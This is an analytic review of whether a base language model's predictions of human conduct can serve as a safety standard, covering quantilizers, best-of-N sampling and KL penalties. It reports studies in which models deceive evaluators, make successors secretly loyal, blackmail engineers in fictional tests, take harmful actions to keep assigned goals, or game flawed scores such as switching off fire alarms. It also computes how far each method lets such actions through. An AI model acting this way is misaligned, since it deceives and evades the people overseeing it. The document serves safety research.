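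Predictions of individuals got slightly worse at the same time, which can happen when a model gets better at matching the spread of answers. If half of the participants answer 2 and half answer 6, a model that always predicts 4 is always off by two points but gets the spread completely wrong. A model that predicts 2 half the time and 6 the other half gets the spread right but is often off by four points. A safety method that relies on a base model's whole distribution needs the model to get the spread right.

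Fine-tuning helped far more when the new question was close to something in the training data. When the training data included some of a study's conditions, fine-tuning reduced the distance between the model's predictions and people's responses on the remaining conditions from 0.219 to 0.063.

The strongest evidence about deliberately new settings comes from *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026). Manning and Horton began with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Each player gets the amount they ask for, plus a bonus if it is exactly one shekel less than the other player's request. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20, someone who expects that asks for 19, and so on. They wrote prompts describing different depths of this reasoning and picked the mixture of prompts that brought GPT-4o's answers closest to those of the people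 in the original experiment.

They then varied the rules to define 883,320 games, nearly all of them surely new. In one, players choose a number from 5 to 14, receive that number minus two, and both get a bonus if their numbers differ by exactly six. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the prompted model gave people's choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o gave them without the special prompts. The ratio was 1.48 against a standard model of strategic reasoning and 1.38 against game-theoretic equilibrium, so GPT-4o without the prompts was the worst predictor of the four by this measure.

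Because the games were a random sample, the result should hold across the whole set of 883,320, but it is not evidence about games outside the set. A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that a perfect fit in one setting may not carry over to another. Prompts that told the model to always pick a particular number could reproduce the original data perfectly, but when the rules changed, they were mostly no better than having no prompt.

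### Only situations that people can be put in

All of this evidence comes from situations that researchers could put people in. The games in Manning and Horton's study were new, but in each one a person picked a number for a small payment. Nobody can run an experiment in which a thousand night managers discover that a robot is building a copy of itself. Researchers could describe the event in a survey and ask people what they would do, but the answers may differ from how people would act in a real emergency.

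The experiments also supply the options, such as two keys to press or numbers on a scale, and people might reasonably choose any of them. The scores therefore measure how well a model divides probability among ordinary actions, but they provide little information about how much probability it assigns to actions that no person would take, because the experiments rarely include those actions as options.

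## Situations that only an AI could be in

In the warehouse story, there is a fact about what the night manager would do, even if nobody knows it. Now suppose the parts have arrived, and the robot has to decide what the second robot will value. It could follow the owner's specification or make the second robot loyal to the first. No person has ever faced this choice, so the base model's prediction can't be checked against human conduct.

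Some human choices are a little like an AI's choice of what values to give its successor. Parents raise children, founders pick successors, and retiring managers leave instructions. But a parent can't set a child's values directly, and a founder can't make a thousand copies of the next director. The model's prediction depends on which comparison it uses, and the right one can't be determined from human records. The model can also draw on fiction and commentary about AI, but the people who wrote them were imagining the choice too, often for a plot or a warning.

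### The expected character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a language model to an author. During pretraining it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, the probability of an action is an average over the characters that the text might be describing:

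p(action | text) = Σ p(character | text) · p(action | character, text)

The figures below are invented. They show how a model might arrive at the probability that the robot secretly makes its successor loyal to itself.

| Character the robot might be | Weight | Probability of secret loyalty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutiful machine from a product manual | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Rebel machine from science fiction | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
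| Ambitious human employee | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.302 |

If a more sinister opening doubled the rebel's weight to 0.60 and cut the dutiful machine's to 0.30, the total probability of the disloyal act would rise to 0.57. With the original opening, once the robot commits this first disloyal act, the rebel's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.89. If each character is as likely to commit a second disloyal act as the first, the probability of that second act is 0.82. A twin hypothesis gains weight in the same way after its first odd prediction comes true.

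Marks and colleagues give an example of a character that seems to come from writing about AI. They started a response for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic assistant, with reasoning about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in stories of AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that anything in the assistant's later training encouraged this goal. In an example of a human character, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

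Some traits are rare in both kinds of character. Marks and colleagues list comfort with being turned off, comfort with having no lasting memory, and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. Situations that only an AI could be in often call for these traits, so a base model has few examples of them to draw on.

The same researchers tested the base model underlying Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the text, a user flips a coin to choose between a task that the finished assistant prefers and one that it avoids, such as planning to poison a city's water. The finished assistant gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, while the base model usually gave each outcome about 50%. We would expect this if a base model has no stake of its own in the outcome and produces preferences only as part of a character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully characters explain the behaviour of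 assistants, since later training might create goals that belong to no character.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

If a model's predictions are based on an expected character, changing the writing about AI in its training data should change what it predicts an AI will do. Tice and colleagues tested this directly. They hypothesized that accounts of badly behaved AI in the training data make a model more likely to behave badly when it plays an AI, a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. In their terms, such accounts worsen the model's alignment prior for that character.

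They compared four base models with 6.9 billion parameters, each with a different training mixture:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories of hostile robots and similar beings. This took out about 9% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of the rest.
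- A third model learned from ordinary web text plus synthetic documents in which AIs choose a misaligned action. These made up about 1% of the total.
- The last model had the same proportion of synthetic documents, but in these the AIs choose the aligned action.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. In the successor scenario, the AI can pass on its developers' goals or "make your successor primarily loyal to preserving your own values and objectives". The misaligned option includes deceiving the evaluators, "since this preserves continuity of purpose across AI generations".

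Each prompt began with a statement that the model was an artificial intelligence and ended just before the answer letter. The researchers averaged the results across eight formats (four layouts, each with the options in both orders).

For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models had written thousands of synthetic training documents about AIs in similar positions, including news stories, research papers and film plots. The 1,503 questions based on textbooks had no such documents, so they tested whether the effect extended to other scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

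| Training mixture | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training | Textbook questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Extra misaligned examples | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Extra aligned examples | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data reduced misaligned choices, but adding good examples reduced them far more. Adding bad examples had only a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. The filtered model had little writing about AI to draw on but still chose the aligned action most of the time, perhaps because ordinary human norms against lying were enough for many of the questions.

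Post-training used about 2.15 million example conversations, then pairs of better and worse responses. For the last two columns, the prompts described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. Without that description, the rates on the article questions were 35%, 31%, 27% and 13%, in the order of the table. The differences between mixtures shrank but didn't disappear. Oddly, the model with extra misaligned examples ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

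### A thousandth of the training text

The timing of the synthetic documents mattered a great deal. Tice and colleagues took the finished unfiltered model and trained copies of it on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The copy trained on misaligned examples chose the misaligned action in 74% of the article questions and 68% of the textbook questions, compared with 0.9% and 0.6% for the copy trained on aligned examples.

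Both models were trained on all the web text that the unfiltered model learned from. Their training data differed in about 500 million of 551 billion tokens, or less than 0.1%. If we treat the rates on the article questions as probabilities in a single scenario, an agent that always took the misaligned action would diverge from one model by 0.3 nats and from the other by 4.7. The differing tokens added no new evidence about human conduct, so neither figure can measure what people would do.

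A developer who uses a base model as a standard is therefore also relying on whatever text about AI was in the model's training data, especially near the end of training.

### What a rate of 45% means

A model can have a misalignment rate near 50% without responding to the content of the options. If a model always answers A, its rate is exactly 50%, because each question appears in both orders. If it picks by letter on 80% of the questions and by content on the other 20%, where it chooses the misaligned action a quarter of the time, its rate is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 45%. Tice and colleagues report that the unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, although for most prompts every model chose the first option 40% to 60% of the time. The unfiltered model's 45% rate is therefore weak evidence that ordinary web text makes a model predict misaligned actions. The 9% and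 74% rates are harder to explain by position preference because they are far from 50%.

The wording of the options could also raise or lower the rate. The researchers designed each misaligned action to be useful for a wide range of goals, and the successor option includes an explicit motive. That motive might make the option more plausible for an AI character, or it might make the option look like the wrong answer in an ethics quiz. A real agent would have to think of the deception without being shown it as an option.

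A model's training data may already describe these scenarios. The successor question comes from a passage in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which an AI called Agent-4 works out how to align Agent-5 to itself. No human has lived through that event, but recent web text used for training could include the story and many discussions of it. The test shows how a model applies existing ideas about AI risk. The results could be quite different for a situation that no writer has imagined.

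The models are small and perform about as well as Llama 2, a model from 2023. Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each mixture, so they couldn't measure how much the rates vary between training runs.

### Larger models and later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned examples and another on the same amount of misaligned ones, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

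On the original questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, and they were smaller still on the textbook questions. On most of the chat tests, the two kinds of document had similar effects, and both left the model at least as well aligned as the copy trained without them. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any writing about alignment may make the subject more prominent for the model, whichever action the AI in the document takes. That would count against a simple version of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model copies the conduct it reads about. But these tests came after the reasoning training, so they are weak evidence about the base model's predictions.

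Evidence from Anthropic fits the idea of an expected character better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tool use. The researchers conclude that in the unfamiliar setting the models fell back on expectations from pretraining and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. In a fictional test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

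Kutasov and colleagues also found that 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Tice and colleagues had little success with fiction, including versions of public-domain novels with a kindly AI companion added. They suspected that their models were too small to generalize from gentle stories to high-stakes choices, or that too much of each story was about other things.

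Another experiment seems to contradict the finding that late documents have the most influence. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on text that included short first-person reflections by an AI with stated values. They then tested the models on two-option dilemmas, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. Models trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining made fewer risky choices, while those given them only at the end did not improve. The gap between the two grew from about 4 percentage points to 19 with a larger model and more data.

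The contradiction mostly disappears once we separate base models from assistants. Minder and colleagues tested their models after post-training. Tice and colleagues found that late documents had the larger effect on base models, but after post-training, the model with aligned examples throughout chose the misaligned action least often. It did so 13% of the time, compared with 24% when the examples appeared only in midtraining and 15% when they came at the very end. Late text may shift a base model's predictions most, while the effect of early text may better survive later training. Only the shift in the base model matters for a method that uses the base model itself as the standard.

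### From two options to open-ended action

An agent in the real world doesn't choose its actions from options labeled A and B. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured how much this difference matters. They wrote conflicts in which a model can keep an assigned goal only by doing some harm, and presented the same 94 conflicts in several ways. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an assistant, so the results don't tell us how often a base model would choose the harmful action.

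| How the model responds | Rate of harmful action |
|---|---|
| Chooses one of two letters | 37.5% |
| Describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Calls a software tool | 73.8% |
| Works in a mailbox, with the harmful option pointed out | 45.3% |
| Works in a mailbox, and has to infer the harmful option | 25.4% |
| Works in a mailbox, and has to find the facts as well | 2.8% |

The last figure looks reassuring, but the model rarely refused. In 84% of those runs it never resolved the conflict at all. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two explanations with a simple identity:

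rate of harmful action = share of runs resolved × share of resolved runs that are harmful

This is 0.869 × 0.849 for the tool call and roughly 0.16 × 0.17 for the hardest mailbox. A more capable agent with the same preferences could therefore do harm much more often if it found all the facts.

The forced choice did predict behaviour when the action followed immediately. When the researchers inserted one of the two letters as the model's answer and then asked it to act, it took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful letter and 3% of the time after the other. Adding a fictional setting had a much larger effect. When the bare question left the model evenly split, putting the same conflict in a story typically made the odds about 1,900 to 1 against harm. Kutasov and colleagues inferred the opposite about dramatic stories and Claude, so we can't assume that a story always makes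 an AI character behave worse.

Open-ended tests are harder to run on a base model because it may continue the text without answering the question. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without the usual chat format, it continued the text as part of a programming file. They say that completions like this closely resemble those of a base model. If only a tenth of a base model's continuations of the successor scenario included a choice, a 45% preference for secret loyalty would mean a 4.5% probability of that action. None of these experiments measured how often a base model playing an AI makes a choice.

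## Whether likely actions are acceptable actions

If a base model predicted people perfectly, in new situations as well as familiar ones, its probabilities would match how often people take each action. They wouldn't show which actions are acceptable, and a safety method requires that information. People do many things they shouldn't, and they seldom do some things that nearly everyone would welcome.

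### Likely, approved and permissible

An action is likely in a situation if people often take it there. It is approved if most people say it is acceptable when asked. It is permissible if taking it isn't wrong, whatever the majority thinks. Approval and permissibility usually coincide, but not always. For centuries, most people in many countries accepted that teachers should beat their pupils, and few who condemn the practice now would say it was permissible until opinion changed.

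Reading text messages while driving is wrong, and most people disapprove of it, but many drivers do it. Giving a kidney to a stranger is admirable but rare. Suppose 20% of drivers would look at a buzzing phone and one adult in a million would donate a kidney. A policy certain to look at the phone would have a KL divergence of 1.6 nats from a perfect model of people, and a policy certain to donate would have a divergence of 13.8 nats. A penalty on KL divergence would therefore be much larger for donating the kidney than for looking at the phone.

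An act that is rare overall can also be the obvious choice in unusual circumstances. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked US residents to judge 148 cases in which someone might break a rule. In one case, a stranger will kill a man's son unless the man paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter. Hardly anyone has done this to save a life, but 87% of respondents accepted it. Only 3% accepted breaking all the neighbour's windows for $100. The study labels breaking a rule as permissible if most respondents accept it, so the labels record approval.

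### What people write down

A base model could predict text perfectly and still be wrong about how often people do things, because writers record conduct selectively. In a town where cashiers take a million payments a year and pocket the money from ten of them, the local paper might report all ten thefts, while only one honest payment in 100,000 appears in print. The town's texts would then describe about ten thefts and ten honest payments, so about half of the payments in print would be thefts, compared with one in 100,000 of all payments.

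Other kinds of writing make people's conduct look better than it is. People leave their own faults out of letters and memoirs, and staff manuals describe what employees should do. A model can learn how crime reports differ from staff manuals and predict each correctly. But anyone who uses the model as a standard of conduct has to choose which kind of text to put the question in, and that choice affects the answer.

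### Moral and immoral endings

Moral Stories, a dataset that Emelin and colleagues published in 2021, can be used to compare likelihood and morality directly. Each of its 12,000 short stories begins with a norm, a situation and a character's intention, and has both a moral and an immoral ending. In one story, the norm is that it's hurtful not to answer a parent's phone calls. Todd is with friends and wants to go to a bar when his parents call. He answers and promises to call back later before going to the bar in the moral ending, but ignores the call and goes in the immoral one.

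*HISTOIRESMORALES* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) translated the stories into French and adapted them to French life by changing names, shops and sports. Four French annotators checked a sample of 500 and rejected the label of only 1% of the moral actions and 4.2% of the immoral ones, so most of the labels are fairly uncontroversial.

The researchers then tested two base models, Mistral 7B and the 1.3-billion-parameter CroissantLLM, to see which ending was more likely under each. They used three measures. The first, perplexity, is e raised to the average loss per token, calculated here over the whole story. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The others are the total probability of the ending and that probability adjusted for length. The table shows how often the moral ending came out as more likely.

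| Base model and language | Perplexity | Total probability | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, English | 44.3% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| Mistral, French | 49.1% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| CroissantLLM, English | 50.2% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| CroissantLLM, French | 50.8% | 55.6% | 56.6% |

Random guessing on 12,000 pairs would almost always give a figure within 1.5 points of 50%, so the figures furthest from 50% aren't just noise. But they fall on both sides of 50%, and none is far from it. Knowing which ending a model gives a higher probability is therefore almost no help in identifying the moral one. This doesn't mean that the models predict wrongdoing half the time, because the dataset supplies exactly one moral and one immoral ending for every story.

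### What else the comparison measures

Longer sentences usually have lower total probabilities, but length had little effect here. The moral and immoral actions average 17.3 and 17.5 tokens in English, and adjusting for length changed the results by about one point at most. The choice of measure had a larger effect. For Mistral in English, the results from perplexity and total probability differed by more than five points.

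Wording is harder to rule out as an explanation. Each ending is one way of describing an action, so a rare word could make a moral ending unlikely even if the action is common. The norm may also make the wrong ending more likely by mentioning the same things. One story opens with the norm that credit card fraud is bad, and its two endings have a student either taking a weekend job or using stolen credit cards. The norm makes "credit cards" more likely to appear again. A story that opens with a rule may also lead readers to expect that someone will break it. The likelihood tests always included the norm, so they can't separate these influences from any expectation about how people behave.

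### Why the paper calls models aligned

In a different experiment from the one in the table, Leteno and colleagues showed instruction-tuned models both actions and asked which they would choose. Without the norm in the prompt, Mistral chose the moral action in 92% of the English stories and Llama 3.1 8B in 96%, leaving out the stories that Llama refused to answer. With the norm, the rates were 94% and 98%. These results fit the claim in the paper's summary that language models are "generally aligned with human moral norms by default", although that claim seems to contradict the table.

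Yet when the researchers measured perplexity in the same instruction-tuned Mistral, the moral ending scored better only 46% of the time. Asking a model what to choose calls for a judgement, while perplexity measures how well a sentence continues a story. The summary therefore fairly describes assistants answering moral questions, but it doesn't apply to the probabilities of a base model. The researchers conclude later in the paper that models are likely to align with moral and immoral behaviour "with equal probability".

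A further experiment suggests that Mistral's base model can distinguish moral endings from immoral ones. The researchers used pairs from the dataset to train it to prefer one kind or the other. Its preferences shifted after 84 pairs, and after 840 it favoured the kind it had been trained to prefer almost every time. It probably didn't learn the whole difference between right and wrong from 840 pairs, so much of the information must already have been in the model. But a safety method that used this information would depend on people's moral labels as well as on likelihood.

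### Between the average and the ideal

Text contains ideals as well as descriptions, and a model may mix the two. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, propose that a model's samples reflect both what is statistically normal and what is ideal. To test this, they asked models three separate questions about a quantity, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. The answers give an average A, an ideal I and a sample S. The measure of drift is

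α = (A − S) · sign(A − I)

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample lies on the ideal's side of the average. If a model gives an average of 4 hours, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 3, α is 1. Dividing α by the distance between the average and the ideal gives 0.5, so the sample lies halfway between them.

In the most controlled test, Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the hours that a hundred people spent on it, with a grade for each number. They drew the hours from a bell curve with a mean of 45.

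GPT-4's samples averaged 46.7 hours when higher numbers had better grades, 36.5 when lower numbers did, and 45.0 when numbers near the mean had the best grades. GPT-4 reported the average correctly in every version, so a mistake about the average can't explain why its samples shifted with the grades.

The researchers also asked the models about 500 real quantities in ten areas of life. The models included five Llama base models, which the researchers compared with the assistants made from them. The table shows how often the sample fell on the same side of the average as the ideal.

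| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

Only the smallest base model's result could easily be due to chance. Sivaprasad and colleagues infer that the drift seems to begin in pretraining and that later training strengthens it, although they say its origin needs more study. The stronger drift in assistants fits Shapira and colleagues' view that assistant training makes models' predictions more normative. Part of the increase may have another cause, since *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a general failure of sampling to instruction tuning.

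The test of real quantities can suggest drift towards the ideal where there is none, a problem the glubbing test avoids. If nine people watch 2 hours of television and a tenth watches 12, the average is 3 hours, but a random sample will be below it nine times out of ten. If the ideal is also below 3 hours, those samples will seem to have drifted towards it. The averages and ideals are also the models' own answers, so the results don't show how far the samples were from real human behaviour.

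People may not share the ideals that a model drifts towards, so the drift may not make its likely actions better than people's or help a safety method. The correlation between the size of the drift in models and in people was −0.02. The researchers also had GPT-4 act as a doctor and estimate recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. The estimate fell on the ideal's side of the average in 26 cases, and the ideal was usually a shorter recovery. A hospital that relied on such estimates could send patients home too soon.

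### The case for the proxy

Likelihood can be a useful guide to whether an action is acceptable, even if many likely actions are wrong. Most of what people do in ordinary life is at least tolerable, and other people can prevent or remedy much of the rest, for example with locks, refunds and courts. A system that sampled its actions from a perfect model of people would behave about as well as a randomly chosen person in the same position. It would sometimes lie or cut corners but would very rarely attempt anything catastrophic.

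That rarity is the proxy's main attraction, and formal guarantees based on the proxy depend on it. If one person in a billion would release a deadly virus given the chance, a policy certain to do so would diverge from the model by 20.7 nats. A strict limit on divergence would rule out that policy, along with some admirable acts such as the kidney donation. It may be reasonable to give up those acts to avoid a catastrophe. The Moral Stories results don't seriously weaken this argument, because most of the stories concern everyday matters such as friendships, school and meals.

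People also tend to prefer more probable text. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring* describes an analysis of 6,874 pairs of responses in which human raters favoured the responses to which base models assigned higher probability. This supports using likelihood to judge how an answer reads, but not whether the actions it describes are acceptable, because a rater can enjoy a well-written account of a robbery without approving of robbery.

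Scale weakens the argument even in familiar situations. If a million copies of a system each make a thousand decisions, and each decision has a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, we should expect one catastrophe. A person who behaves badly also has limited time and access, but an AI system with the same habits may not.

### When there is no practice to predict

In familiar situations, people's habits contain information about consequences. Millions of employees have signed for deliveries. When signing caused trouble, someone complained, employers changed the rules, and employees learned to check the paperwork. A habit that persists after such corrections is probably tolerable. Likewise, if people could easily do something but almost never do it, many of them have probably noticed a good reason not to.

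Nobody has experience with a sorting robot that orders parts for a second robot. A perfect model might predict that 80% of night managers would sign for the parts because the paperwork looks routine. A policy of always signing would then diverge from the model by only 0.2 nats. But managers got into the habit of signing when deliveries couldn't help a machine copy itself, so the fact that most would sign is weak evidence that signing is wise here. Cutting the power might be better, and it might be rare only because few managers would think of it in time.

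People can still judge new cases when someone describes them. Jin and colleagues included a made-up summer camp rule against "cannonballing", or jumping into the pool with a big splash. When the rule was meant to protect artwork from water, 32% of respondents would let a small child jump in if she splashed but made little noise. When it was meant to prevent noise, 70% would let a child jump in to escape a bee. The respondents had no established custom to follow, so they probably considered the rule's purpose and what the child needed.

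This gives some hope of predicting approval in new situations, but the study didn't measure what anyone would do at the pool. The respondents disagreed even though they knew why the rule existed and what the jump would affect. The night manager, by contrast, doesn't know what a second robot would do. A perfect model could predict how many of a thousand people would approve of signing for the delivery if we described it to them, but many of them might change their minds if the second robot started ordering parts for a third.

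## Safety methods that use the base model as a standard of conduct

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of its warehouse at night and scores it on the number of parcels sorted by morning. Dust keeps setting off the fire alarms, which stops the line, so switching the alarms off would raise the score. The company forgot to include fire safety in the score, but hardly any human manager would switch off the alarms. A developer can therefore let the AI pursue the score while keeping its actions close to what managers would do, using a base model to estimate how likely a manager would be to take each action.

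Quantilizers, best-of-N sampling, and reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty or budget all work this way. To compare their guarantees, assume that one manager in a million would switch off the alarms and that no other action scores as well.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximizes its score. It needs a trusted distribution D over actions, a score, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best ones that together have probability q under D, and picks one of these at random in proportion to D. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the resulting probabilities:

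Q(a) = D(a)/q if action a scores above the cutoff

Q(a) = 0 if it scores below the cutoff

An action exactly at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D, so with q = 0.01 the chance of switching off the alarms rises from one in a million to at most one in 10,000.

The same limit applies to costs that the score leaves out. If these hidden costs are never negative, then

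average cost under Q ≤ (average cost under D) / q

If managers' oversights cost $5 a night on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 costs at most $500 a night on average, however badly the company designed the score. Taylor also proved that no other rule can give a better guarantee without further knowledge of the costs. All the hidden cost might come from the action whose probability a rule raises by the largest factor, so the only protection is to cap that factor. A quantilizer gets the highest score possible under a given cap.

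The guarantee assumes that managers rarely cause serious hidden harm and, less obviously, that there is a limit on the hidden good they do. Suppose that on one shift in a thousand a manager stops the line to put out a fire and saves $999,000, while each of the other 999 shifts does $1,000 of unnoticed damage to the machines. The average hidden cost is zero. A quantilizer that avoids stopping the line still damages the machines without ever putting out a fire, so it costs $1,000 a shift, and scaling up both amounts makes the loss as large as we like. Carey shows that without a limit on hidden good, only copying the managers exactly has any guarantee.

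Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned, and the agent that maximized this score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers achieved the true goal better than the maximizing agent in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only in one of those two, a pinball game.

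MIRI warns that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. Suppose that switching off the alarms takes three steps, and that managers who reach each step take it 1% of the time. The whole sequence then has a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately can raise that probability to 1. If it chooses among whole plans instead, the probability is at most one in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions in environments with a finite number of states, and shows that finding the right policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

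### A language model as the trusted distribution

The theory doesn't specify where D comes from. A forum post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests using a language model trained on human text as D, with a prompt that introduces the writer as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. Sampling many answers and keeping one of the best gives an approximate quantilizer.

The post's conclusion is pessimistic. When q is close to 1, the system is about as safe as a person but hardly more capable. As q shrinks, the system relies on answers to which the model assigns less and less probability, and some of these may come from characters who aren't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. The computation required also grows quickly, since an answer in the top 1% takes about 100 samples to find and one in the top millionth takes about a million.

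One commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't start from a model of people, not safer than the language model itself. They thought the trade-off between power and safety mattered less than the possibility that the training distribution is unsafe. Tice and colleagues' results support this concern. Even the base model they trained on good examples late in training chose the misaligned action 0.9% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to 90%.

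Another commenter objected that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit. The theorem requires only a small average cost under D, but nobody can check that average without knowing how rare extremely costly actions are. An action that costs a billion dollars adds $1,000 to the average even if its probability is one in a million.

What counts as unusual also changes as people's habits change. MIRI suggested in 2015 that a quantilizer would not hand its task to a score-maximizing AI if doing so was very unlikely under D. Now that millions of people delegate work to AI, a model trained on recent text may no longer assign that action a low probability.

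### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is simpler. The system draws N answers from the base model, scores them, and returns the best. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that it returns a particular answer y, assuming that no two answers have the same score:

P(y) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

Here F(y) is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. Because switching off the alarms has the top score, its F is 1 and its F⁻ is 0.999999. With N = 100, its probability is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10,000.

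Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, because the answer must appear among the N samples. It therefore needs the same assumptions about that distribution as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, and it has the same limit on hidden harm. The quantilizer scores slightly better, because a random draw from the top 1% ranks on average about 0.5% from the top, while the best of 100 samples ranks about 1%.

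Researchers had often used ln N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence between best-of-N and the base model. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. For N = 100, the bound is about 3.6 nats. If the base model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases.

### KL penalties and budgets

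A quantilizer and best-of-N select from a fixed model's outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and a KL penalty pulls it back towards a reference model. If the reference is the base model, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ base)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Beirami and colleagues give the solution:

π(a) ∝ base(a) · exp(reward(a)/β)

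How much more likely an action becomes depends on its reward. Suppose switching off the alarms earns one point and everything else earns nothing. With β = 0.1, the odds of switching them off rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability rises from one in a million to 2.2%. With β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰ and the probability rises to 99.8%. A penalty therefore protects against a bad action only if the base model gives that action a probability low enough to offset the reward it could earn.

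A KL budget sets a maximum on the total divergence over an episode, whatever the rewards. Let p be the base model's probability of switching off the alarms and x the trained policy's. The policy can reach x with the least divergence by leaving the relative probabilities of all the other actions unchanged. We can then treat those actions as a single outcome:

KL = x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)]

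If p is one in a million and x is 9.5%, this gives

0.095 · ln(0.095/0.000001) + 0.905 · ln(0.905/0.999999) ≈ 1.09 − 0.09 = 1.00 nat

A budget of 1 nat lets the AI switch off the alarms on nearly 10% of nights, and a budget of 10 nats lets it do so on about 76%. Over an episode of 1,000 tokens, 10 nats is an average of only 0.01 nats per token.

### The guarantees compared

All these limits depend on the probability that the model gives to the bad action, which may be much higher than the rate at which people take it. Suppose the model gives it 0.1%, as an ideal learner can when a slightly longer program fits all the data equally well. The table shows the highest probability of the bad action that each method allows in that case.

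| Method | Model gives the action one in a million | Model gives the action 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.01% | 10% |
| Best of 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| KL budget of 1 nat | 9.5% | 22% |
| KL budget of 4.6 nats | 38% | 75% |
| KL budget of 10 nats | 76% | no limit |

The last entry is "no limit" because a policy certain to switch off the alarms has a divergence of only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The imitator's error raises the limit about a thousandfold for the quantilizer and best-of-N. It changes the KL limits by a smaller factor, but only because they were already so loose.

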